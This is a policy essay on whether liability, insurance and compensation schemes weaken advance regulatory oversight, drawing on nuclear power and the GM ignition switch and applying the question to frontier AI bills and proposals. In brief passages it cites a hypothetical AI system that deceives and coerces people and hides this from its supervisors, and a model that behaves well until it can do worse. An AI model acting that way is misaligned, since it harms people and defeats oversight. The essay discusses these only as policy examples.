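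The 1957 law strengthened advance oversight while limiting liability. It required a permanent committee of experts to review each power reactor's licence application and required the committee's reports to be public. The previous year, the Atomic Energy Commission had approved construction of a reactor near Detroit despite doubts among its expert advisers, and had tried to keep their report private. This angered Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the law's sponsors. Congress was offering to pay for accidents, so it had a strong reason to demand better checks, much as Kane and Demirguc-Kunt suggest that a government should demand powers over banks before insuring them.

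In 1977 a federal trial judge found that the limit on liability tended to encourage irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court disagreed the next year, in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It held that the limit did not change how strictly officials reviewed licence applications, and that the operator would probably suffer the largest loss from an accident.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 supports the Court's second argument. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. The operator had a strong reason to avoid the accident even without unlimited liability. An AI developer would have less reason to guard against harm that falls mainly on other people, such as damage from a computer worm built with its model.

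The Court's first argument is incomplete, because officials could have become complacent even though the law did not tell them to examine applications less thoroughly. A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found complacency and criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in 1975. But it attributed the problem to a widespread belief that reactors were already safe enough and to a focus on equipment over operators, rather than to the liability limit.

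The NRC responded with stricter requirements, and operators created their own organisation to inspect one another's plants. Another accident would cost all of them money through the pool, and it could also lead the government to close their reactors. These motives are impossible to separate, so the organisation is only limited evidence that sharing the cost of accidents leads an industry to demand better safety.

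In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reorganise and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. He argued in the order that slow, overcautious licensing had held back nuclear power, not that the Price-Anderson Act already protected victims.

### The General Motors ignition switch

The General Motors (GM) case shows what a lawsuit can reveal to a regulator. GM had fitted millions of small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily, so a jolt or a heavy key ring could shut off the engine and disable the airbags.

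In the United States, manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards and do not need a regulator's approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects afterwards and can order a recall. Recalls prevent further accidents, but this system provides less oversight than licensing would.

NHTSA missed several chances to find the defect. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating why airbags had failed in these cars, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. His colleagues saw no clear trend and declined. The agency also had a Wisconsin police officer's report that linked the airbags' failure in one fatal crash to the position of the ignition switch.

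Brooke Melton died in a crash in Georgia in her Chevrolet Cobalt in March 2010, and her parents sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer bought a new ignition switch and compared it with the one from her car. The new switch was harder to turn because it had a longer internal component, yet GM had not changed the switch's part number. In April 2013 the family's lawyer questioned the GM engineer responsible for the switch under oath. He denied knowing about the change, though documents later showed that he had approved it in 2006.

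GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013. It began its recall in February 2014, about ten months after the engineer's testimony and nearly four years after Melton's death, and eventually recalled 2.6 million cars for this defect. A GM-financed compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid about $595 million.

The lawsuit succeeded because the family's lawyer could demand documents, pay an expert and question GM's staff. A compensation fund might never have uncovered the changed switch. GM's own fund opened only after the recall, when the defect was already public, and it decided which crashes the switch had caused. A fund that pays without investigating why an accident happened gives regulators even less information.

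But lawsuits do not always alert the regulator to a danger. GM had settled earlier claims over crashes in these cars without a recall, and settlements often require the victim's family to keep information confidential. Plaintiffs' lawyers may also stay silent. In 2001 the *New York Times* reported that lawyers suing over defective Firestone tyres had noticed a pattern of failures in 1996 but had not told NHTSA, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would harm their cases. This is close to Reuter's model, in which the right to sue gives victims less reason to help the authority.

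Congress had tried to solve this problem in 2000, after the Firestone scandal, by requiring manufacturers to tell NHTSA about claims of deaths and injuries. That was not enough in the GM case, where NHTSA had information about suspicious crashes but failed to understand it, and some of its staff misunderstood how the airbags worked. As with LCF, the agency needed both more warnings and people who could connect them.

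Liability also failed to make GM open about the defect. The company improved the switch in 2006 without recalling the older cars, and the unchanged part number made the improvement hard to detect. GM's internal investigators mostly blamed incompetence and poor communication, so we can't assume that fear of lawsuits fully explains the lack of openness. Still, the case gives reason to doubt that liability encourages companies to report dangers promptly.

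Private lawsuits revealed the failure that led Congress to give the regulator more power. The government's auditors criticised NHTSA in 2015 for poor data, inadequate training and weak investigations, but did not find that the agency had relied on private lawsuits to do its work. Later that year, Congress passed a law to raise the maximum fine for a series of safety violations from $35 million to $105 million.

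### How the cases compare

| Case | Main remedy | Advance oversight before | Advance oversight after | What documents say about a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | FSCS cover for some investors, then a special government scheme | Authorisation, but little supervision | Stricter supervision | Gloster blames other failings |
| Pike River | No-fault accident compensation | Two mining inspectors | A new safety regulator and a stricter law | The Royal Commission blames other causes |
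| Childhood vaccines | No-fault programme with limits on lawsuits | Licensing | Licensing, plus compulsory injury reports | One law created the remedy and the extra monitoring |
| Nuclear power | Insurance and an industry pool, with limited liability | Licensing | Licensing with compulsory expert review | One law limited liability and strengthened review, and the Supreme Court rejected a claim of harm to safety |
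| GM ignition switch | Lawsuits, then GM's compensation fund | Safety standards and recalls | The same, with larger possible fines | A lawsuit exposed what NHTSA had missed |

No official in these cases admits doing less because victims would receive compensation. This is only weak evidence that compensation did not crowd out oversight, because few officials would write that down. The inquiries also concentrated on particular accidents or firms, so they were unlikely to discover whether a minister had rejected a larger inspection budget years earlier because a compensation scheme already existed.

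The vaccine and nuclear laws are better evidence about legislators, since Congress decided on compensation and oversight together. Both industries needed protection from lawsuits badly enough that Congress could demand something in return. Congress would have had less leverage over an industry that was growing quickly without protection. Federal licensing also came before the limits on liability in both industries, so legislators were adding to an existing system of approval rather than deciding whether to create one.

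## Legal and economic analysis of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers have grown quickly without the special protection from lawsuits that American vaccine makers and nuclear operators received, and no federal agency licenses their models. If a model injures someone, tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which people sue over injuries, applies by default. Much of the legal debate on AI is about how far to rely on tort law.

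Some general results apply to AI with little change. A developer that could cause more damage than it can pay for has too little incentive to be careful, and a flat levy would not increase that incentive. But hardly anyone outside the companies can assess a model's dangers, so courts, insurers and inspectors all depend on what developers choose to find out.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

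In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best legal basis for suing developers. But he concludes that liability alone would be inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", because fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

If a developer tests whether its model helps people attack power stations and finds that it does, the developer has a record of the danger. After an attack, the victims' lawyers can use that record to argue that the model made the attack possible and that the developer knew it might. Knowledge of the danger can also expose the developer to punitive damages on top of compensation. The lawyers would have a weaker case without the test, but the developer could also present the test as proof that it took care.

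An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the jury. Testing would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, and an accident would cause $100 million of damage. If the developer does not test, victims win 20% of the time and receive $100 million, so it expects to pay

10% × 20% × $100 million = $2 million.

If it tests and the jury treats the results as proof that it knew of the danger, victims might win 60% of the time and receive $300 million:

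5% × 60% × $300 million = $9 million.

Testing would prevent $5 million of expected harm but cost the developer $7 million in extra liability. If the jury instead treats the results as proof of care, victims might win only 10% of the time and receive $100 million. The expected liability is then $0.5 million, and the developer has a reason to test.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits, and cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry that reached a similar conclusion. But nuclear operators benefit from documenting their work well because a regulator already requires them to investigate many risks, whereas an AI developer can often avoid creating the evidence by not investigating the risks.

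Early lawsuits provide some support for both sides. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a suicide, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that the model had passed thorough testing before release. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has some reason to test its model, but mostly with tests it expects the model to pass.

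Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can require those manufacturers to report dangers or test for them. He says AI has no comparable regime, though he also cites recent laws in California and New York that require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols. These laws have narrowed the gap, at least in those states.

Strict liability would not solve the problem. A developer can offer a model through its own servers, where it can record how people use it, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it privately. After a cyberattack, victims would struggle to prove which published model the attacker had used. Developers can therefore reduce their liability by publishing weights, even though this is the more dangerous kind of release. Under negligence, a jury might hold that choice against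 them. Strict liability removes that deterrent because compensation does not depend on whether the developer was careless.

Legislatures could increase damages for developers that failed to investigate risks, disclose harm or employ independent evaluators, and could make directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas are worth exploring but doubts they would be enough, because any duty to pay compensation makes evidence of harm costly to the company that finds it. He wants the law to require developers to investigate, with officials or independent experts checking the work before harm occurs.

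Lawmakers could also stop plaintiffs from using some of what developers tell a regulator. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. A similar rule for AI would make developers more willing to be candid, but victims would lose evidence.

### What a developer with $5 billion would spend

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence liability gives a developer better incentives than strict liability when a catastrophe would bankrupt it. Under strict liability, the developer saves nothing by reducing damage that would still exceed its assets, whereas under negligence, taking extra care might lead a jury to find that it owes nothing.

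In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table uses his figures for the cost and effect of three safety programmes. The last three columns follow from those figures, and the negligence column assumes that courts regard the advanced programme as sufficient care.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence | Expected cost to society |
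|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

This developer would choose the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence, which supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence. But he also says that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, and by his own figures that incentive is too weak. The programme costs $200 million, while even a developer that takes no precautions expects to lose only $100 million.

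If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one, because the advanced programme would no longer protect it. A court that set the right standard would therefore get a worse result than one that set the standard too low. A regulator that could block the release would avoid this problem, since the developer would have to adopt the comprehensive programme or give up the product.

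Ramakrishnan adds that liability could make a developer more reckless after an accident. A developer awaiting a judgment that may bankrupt it could rush out a riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive, much as insolvent American savings associations gambled with insured deposits.

### Charging developers for near misses

Ramakrishnan helped start a debate about how central tort law should be to governing AI. In a later article, he, Van der Merwe and their colleagues treated tort law as a way to fill the gap until governments enact regulation, and as a useful supplement afterwards. Courts can judge each new case on its facts, and companies may find many courts harder to influence than one agency. But a victim may never learn that a criminal used AI, and harm such as election interference rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation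 if they had to choose between the two.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should be the main way to govern AI, because developers know more about their models than regulators do and rules tend to require only precautions that already exist. A developer that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to invent better precautions. Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, so he proposes charging developers punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

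Weil imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would therefore award each participant $20 million on top of the $100,000.

This award is too small to do what Weil wants unless the drug trial was certain to go wrong. If the chance of that accident was 1%, the developer would have expected to pay only $20 million in punitive damages when it released the system, for a risk worth $2 billion. To make it count the whole risk in advance, a court has to divide by the chance of the smaller accident:

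punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × uncollectable loss) ÷ chance of a near miss that leads to payment.

Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss that nobody could collect, and a 1% chance of causing a near miss. The expected catastrophic loss is

0.01% × $10 trillion = $1 billion,

so the punitive damages for the near miss must be

$1 billion ÷ 1% = $100 billion.

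Few developers could pay $100 billion. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that AI companies have struggled to find enough insurance, and that some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion settlement, and $100 billion is about 67 times as much. Google's parent, Alphabet, has made more than $100 billion of profit in a single year, so it could probably pay over time. A developer that depends on investors might have a high market value, but it could lose much of that value after its model nearly caused a catastrophe. If it could pay only $20 billion, the expected charge would be $200 million, a fifth of the risk.

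The punitive damages required depend on how common near misses are. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With 1,000 near misses instead of the 100 in the example, damages of $10 billion would be enough, but with only 10, they would have to be $1 trillion. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as for prescription drugs.

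His disagreement with van der Merwe and colleagues is therefore partly about how much warning there will be. The breaches of July 2026 show that models fail visibly before causing a catastrophe. But as Weil recognises, a model more aware of its situation could behave well until it had the chance to do something much worse.

Current law would also hinder Weil's proposal. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and he would need them to do so for much less serious conduct. In his drug trial example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would satisfy the Constitution. Legislators could change the malice or recklessness requirement more easily than the constitutional limit.

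A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it chose 0.02% when the right figure was 0.2%, the award would be a tenth of what it should be. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates, earlier and with less information. That is true, but unlike a jury, which has to name a sum, an uncertain regulator can ask for more tests.

Disclosure is a more serious problem for the proposal. A developer that could owe $100 billion for a near miss has a strong incentive to hide it. Near misses that harm nobody outside the company would be especially easy to hide, and they might not give anyone grounds to sue. Weil's method would work much better if developers had to report such incidents and inspectors could check that they did.

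Weil also favours strict liability, because he expects courts applying negligence to ask only whether a developer took established precautions. A court hearing a car accident case asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a Pennsylvania decision that a drug company can be negligent merely for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly decide that no careful company would have released a particular model, although under either negligence or strict liability the decision would come after the harm.

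### Mandatory tests and liability together

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) modelled the regulation of AI when its effects on other people are highly uncertain. They found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval is enough to produce the best outcome for society. When testing is cheap, combining mandatory testing with developer liability comes close to that outcome, even if developers cannot pay for all the harm.

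Another invented example shows why the combination can work. A developer has $1 billion and expects to earn $500 million from a new model. There is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it will cause $100 billion of harm. A $20 million test would reveal whether the model is dangerous.

With liability alone, the developer expects to lose 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so it releases the model without running the test, which costs more than that. With mandatory testing alone, it learns whether the model is dangerous but has no financial reason to hold a dangerous one back. With both, a developer whose model fails the test knows that releasing it would cost $1 billion and earn only $500 million, so it doesn't release it. Society avoids an expected loss of $1 billion for $20 million.

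Testing helps with the judgment-proof problem here because it turns a small chance of bankruptcy into a certainty. If a less informative test showed only a 10% chance that a model was dangerous, the developer would expect to lose $100 million and would still release it. The example also assumes that the developer tests honestly and that victims can prove what caused their harm, and Ramakrishnan gives reasons to doubt both.

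In this case, liability strengthens the argument for mandatory testing, because a developer that must pay for harm will change its decisions in response to test results. A legislature that had already enacted liability would gain more from requiring tests than one that had not.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with higher cover for more capable models. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. Insurers would then have a power close to that of a licensing agency, so it matters how carefully they would assess the risks.

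In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on the history of cyber insurance and expect that insurers will not look very carefully at AI developers. A California law passed in 2002 made companies disclose thefts of personal data. Victims began to sue, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs. Many people hoped that insurers would study their claims to learn which precautions worked, then give discounts to companies that adopted them.

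Most cyber insurers set premiums according to a company's revenue and industry. They asked about security in long questionnaires but rarely examined the company's computer systems. A company could truthfully say that it required a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Insurers also had poor data, because many attacks went unreported and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then raised premiums sharply.

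Fear of lawsuits made insurers' data worse. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers may avoid collecting details of an attack because plaintiffs could obtain them and use them against the policyholder. Ramakrishnan's disclosure problem can therefore affect insurers, who are supposed to do the inspecting.

AI insurers have similar difficulties. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether promised safeguards exist. This evidence is mostly about businesses that use AI. A frontier developer would be easier to identify and study, but its models would be harder to assess.

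Others are more optimistic. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard practice. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think that worries about insuring AI liability are exaggerated, and point out that American cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business. The size of that market suggests that companies will be able to buy cover for many AI risks, but it is little evidence that insurers will make the models safer.

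### An insurer for a few developers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers could do better if lawmakers designed the market for that purpose. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has a stake in the idea but did not fund the research.

The paper compares two ways to make insurance compulsory. One would apply to many AI companies, require about $100 million of cover and let insurers exclude some risks. Trout expects this to achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent and are therefore unlikely to restrain it.

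The better version would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from a financially strong insurer that was not a captive. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but above about $500 million there might be no sellers. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, it could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint underwriting association.

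Trout's model for this is American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of private cover for reactors. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what they find. It has only a few customers and no competitors, so it can invest in prevention without a rival taking the benefit. An AI mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who have most of the relevant expertise.

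Those engineers would be inspecting either their own employer or its competitors. A mutual with four or five members might also find it hard to refuse cover to one of them, since refusal would stop that company from releasing its model. Nuclear operators have similar conflicts, but they also have a federal regulator with its own inspectors.

Even $2 billion of cover would give the insurer little reason to prevent the worst accidents. In the earlier example, a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost it

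0.01% × $2 billion = $200,000

on average. It should be willing to spend no more than that to remove a risk worth $1 billion to society. It would have much more reason to prevent the near miss, if that led to a $2 billion claim with a 1% chance. Weil's punitive damages could create such a claim, but California and New York generally do not allow insurance to pay punitive damages. Legislators might have to change that rule before the insurer would share the risk.

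Trout warns that if courts judge negligence by what is normal in the industry, an insurer that covers every developer could limit claims by keeping industry practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers strict liability. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence is about a developer that faces bankruptcy without an insurer, so the best liability standard may depend on whether an insurer has enough money at stake.

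### Industry pools and state backstops

Developers could also share the cost of a disaster after it happened. Trout mentions a proposal by Benjamin Gil Friedman for shared residual liability, under which other frontier developers would pay what the responsible one could not. Each developer would then have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety, but could do little about it unless developers could inspect one another. Erdélyi and Erdélyi's guarantee schemes for AI raise the same question of who would examine the firms.

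A fund financed by a fixed tax would provide even less oversight. Trout cites America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which relies mainly on a tax on each barrel of oil. He thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. This agrees with the evidence on fuel tanks, where risk-based charges worked better than flat ones.

A state backstop would pay for losses above what private insurers cover. Developers might pay for the backstop in advance, and the government could require them to meet minimum safety standards in return for coverage. The charge would be difficult to set, because officials know no more than insurers about the chance of a catastrophe. If they charged too little, the backstop would subsidise risky models.

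The table shows who would probably inspect developers under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Likely inspector | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability insurance | The insurer, often by questionnaire | Little expertise, and competition to sell policies |
| Captive insurer | The developer's own subsidiary | No independence |
| Mutual | Staff of the mutual, with engineers from its members | Members judge themselves and their competitors |
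| Joint underwriting association | Specialists hired by several insurers | Developers hold most of the expertise |
| Shared residual liability | Nobody, unless members gain rights to inspect one another | Competitors guard their secrets |
| Fund with a fixed tax | Nobody, unless a law appoints a regulator | Safer developers pay no less |
| State backstop | The agency that sets the conditions | Pressure to charge too little |

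Several of these arrangements need the government's involvement, but none guarantees that officials will inspect developers. Even under a state backstop, officials might leave inspections to insurers. The best time for the government to demand access to models would be before it grants the backstop. Cyber insurers have asked for federal support at various times, but Schwarcz and Wolff say it is unclear what the government would want from them in exchange. If AI developers cannot find enough private cover, they may ask for similar help, and Congress would then have some of the leverage it had over the nuclear industry in 1957.

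### Private oversight in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes using the threat of lawsuits to encourage developers to accept oversight. The government would authorise several private bodies to set standards for frontier developers and check that they met them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met the standards would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by users misusing their models. California's SB 813 proposed a similar exchange.

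Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, so the private bodies would compete and try different methods. They would examine the whole company, because models change too often for a model's certificate to stay accurate for long. The safeguards Ball has in mind for frontier developers include letting the government test models for national security risks before release, so the framework could increase official testing as well as private checks.

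Voluntary certification that protects developers from liability attracts them only if they expect lawsuits to cost more than certification. If certification costs $30 million, a developer that expects to pay $50 million for misuse of its model will join. It will not join if it expects to pay only $10 million because victims have so much trouble proving causation. Stronger liability would therefore lead more developers to accept oversight, an example of crowding in. But a developer with limited assets values protection only up to the amount it could lose, so the incentive may be too small where the danger is greatest.

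Competition between certifiers could also weaken their standards, since developers would pay for certificates and could choose the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this and relies on the government to supervise the certifiers. To notice a poor inspection, the government would need much of the expertise that a regulator would need to inspect developers itself.

The certifiers might not be very independent either. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the large developers founded and largely staff many of the leading organisations that test models. He suspects that many of these experts still have a financial stake in the developers. They also rely on the developers' permission to study the models. A law that guaranteed access would solve only the problem of permission.

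Protecting developers would also remove lawsuits that might expose a bad certifier. The family's suit against General Motors uncovered a defect that both the company and its regulator had failed to deal with. Under Ball's framework, people hurt by a criminal who misused a certified model might be unable to bring such a suit against the developer. The protection would not cover every accident, such as the breaches of July 2026, in which no customer had misused a model.

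Kierans and colleagues suggest a more official version, in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and limit their liability in return, as with nuclear power. Weil rejects the nuclear model because engineers know how to make reactors safe, while nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A limit on liability would then remove pressure on developers to exceed standards that may be inadequate.

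### Liability as a reason to wait

Most of these arguments concern the limits of liability. Developers may be unable to pay, victims may be unable to prove what happened, and some harms have no obvious plaintiff. These limits would exist even if legislators never used liability as an excuse to avoid regulation. The disclosure problem is closer to an example of liability weakening oversight, because fear of lawsuits can deprive inspectors of evidence, but that fear does not make officials less willing to inspect.

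Cybersecurity provides better evidence of displacement. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, officials and companies believed that insurers could collect data and spread good practice better than the government could. President Biden did not sign a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the intervening years as wasted in the hope that insurers would do this work.

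The expectation that insurers would inspect companies may have displaced oversight here more than the compensation insurers paid. Congress might also have delayed for other reasons, such as opposition from business or disagreement about what companies should report. Still, officials openly regarded insurance as an alternative to public action. None of the inquiries into London Capital & Finance, Pike River or General Motors found that officials had done so in those cases.

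Trout accepts that effective private regulation of AI could similarly prevent the government from developing its own expertise, but replies that insurers sometimes help regulators. For example, insurers promoted airbags and then lobbied for a law to require them. This example shows that private oversight can lead to public oversight, but not how often. Trout says a full answer would need a separate paper.

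In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, the frontier developer Anthropic also used liability as an argument against stronger powers. Weil reports that Anthropic supported a focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its inadequate safety plan had contributed. Weil objects that no court could hold a company to account after human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could still bankrupt it. The letter does not prove that the argument changed any legislator's mind.

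Some academics have made similar arguments. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed AI regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) still preferred liability to both detailed rules and approval before release, though he thought a federal law could combine liability with safety testing. By 2026 Ramakrishnan had changed his mind. He argued that although the science of AI safety was still immature, highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, so the country could no longer rely mainly on lawsuits.

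## Bills and laws that trade liability against advance oversight of AI

While Ramakrishnan was changing his mind about relying on lawsuits, state and federal lawmakers were writing bills on the same question. Their drafts are the most direct evidence on whether a remedy makes legislators less willing to create powers of advance oversight. Each new version of a bill shows what its sponsor added or removed, and a governor who vetoes it has to give reasons, whereas an inspector who visits fewer factories rarely explains why.

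The main episodes fall into four patterns. Some people offer liability instead of oversight, as the crowding-out claim predicts. Others would relieve developers of liability in return for accepting oversight or disclosing information. A third group would add oversight and leave liability largely unchanged, and a fourth wants more of both.

| Pattern | Episode | Liability | Advance oversight | Latest status |
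|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability instead of oversight | Amendments to California's SB 1047 | Suits after harm stay | Fines before harm become rarer | Vetoed September 2024 |
| | Ball's draft federal bill | Existing law stays | Published safety plans only | Published proposal |
| | Treasury Secretary Bessent's testimony | No exemption for developers | Nothing new | Statement, September 2026 |
| Relief in return for oversight or disclosure | Illinois SB 3444 | Protection unless the developer was reckless or meant harm | Published safety reports | Illinois enacted a different bill |
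| | California SB 813 | A court may consider an audit | Voluntary audits | Signed September 2026 |
| Oversight without new liability | EU AI Act | Separate AI liability proposal withdrawn | Testing and incident reports | In force |
| | California SB 53 | Unchanged | Safety plans and incident reports | Law since 2025 |
| | Illinois SB 315 | Unchanged | Annual outside audits | Signed July 2026 |
| | FRONTIER Act | Unchanged | Audits and a power to suspend development | Awaiting a hearing, September 2026 |
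| | Anthropic's draft bill | Unchanged | Outside evaluation and court-ordered halts | Private draft, November 2026 |
| Both together | Senator Blackburn's draft | New claims against developers | Compulsory federal evaluation | Draft, March 2026 |
| | Democratic proposals | Easier lawsuits | Testing and audits before release | Proposed October 2026 |

These are prominent cases rather than a sample of all AI bills, so the number in each group does not show how common the pattern is.

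### SB 1047 and fines before harm

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, originally combined liability with oversight. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sought penalties from a developer that broke these rules, even if no one had been hurt.

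Anthropic objected to penalties of that kind. According to Weil, its letter to lawmakers also opposed requiring developers to use particular safety techniques. Anthropic described AI safety as "a nascent field" in which researchers were still working out the best practices.

That argument also counts against Anthropic's own proposal to make liability depend on whether a safety plan met best practices. If officials can't identify best practices before an accident, a court may struggle to determine afterwards what they were. The court would at least know which precaution had failed, but only because the harm had already happened.

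In August 2024 Wiener amended the bill. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". He also let the attorney general seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to make a developer comply before any harm occurred, so Wiener said the change narrowed pre-harm enforcement but did not eliminate it.

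Under the earlier version, a developer that skipped a required test could have been fined even if the model it released caused no trouble. Under the amended version, the worst outcome for that developer was probably an order to run the test late, so a developer in a hurry had less reason to run it on time.

Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. This is better evidence of influence than the letter alone, because a company asked legislators to rely more on deterrence and they then cut back a power to act in advance. But Wiener needed votes and the governor's signature, and may have given up the fines without believing that lawsuits could replace them. "Reasonable care" was also an easier standard to meet than "reasonable assurance". If liability had been replacing oversight, we would expect the duties that developers could be sued over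 to stay as strict or become stricter. Instead, developers won concessions on both liability and oversight, which looks more like general pressure from industry.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not claim that the courts would be enough. He may have had other reasons for the veto, since much of the technology industry opposed the bill.

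### Existing law as a reason to hold back

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* is the clearest written example of liability replacing oversight. In it, Ball, who also proposed legal protection for certified developers, drafted a federal bill. He argued that AI accountability needs no new law because people harmed by AI can already sue under common law, which judges make case by case. His bill would require developers to publish how they test for serious risks but would not regulate how they build models. It would also bar states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years.

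Ball therefore cites an existing remedy as a reason for restraint. However, he had been warning about state overregulation almost since he started his newsletter, so he would probably have opposed many of these laws even if suing had been harder for victims.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument to a House committee in mid-September 2026. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he said that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make creators liable for what they build. He urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent told CNBC a week later that the government would not give AI companies a liability shield and that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

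Mint reports that in May, about four months before Bessent's September testimony, White House adviser David Sacks persuaded President Trump to scrap a planned order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. The testimony therefore could not have caused that decision. Bessent was reportedly unhappy about it because he feared that AI-led cyberattacks could cause havoc in the banking system. Taken alone, his testimony suggests that he prefers lawsuits to inspections, but he may have praised liability because the review he wanted was no longer available.

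Trump's own remarks are closer to an argument that existing remedies are enough. He said that current law already gave officials adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to a Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters took this as an indication that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

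Some of those existing tools work before harm occurs. On 2 June Trump signed an order on cybersecurity threats from frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). That month a government directive led Anthropic to disable two models for all its customers. Anthropic understood the directive to concern a way around one model's safeguards. The administration was willing to act in advance, but companies cannot plan for a power that officials use without published rules.

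The administration has not consistently favoured lawsuits either. *The Federal AI Policy Framework* quotes White House recommendations that warned Congress against "open-ended liability" and excessive litigation. The warning appeared in a section about protecting children, so it may not reflect the administration's view of catastrophic risks. Still, if the administration expected lawsuits to replace official review, it would have good reason to make suing easier.

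Several senators from both parties have argued that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Their argument supports liability without opposing inspections.

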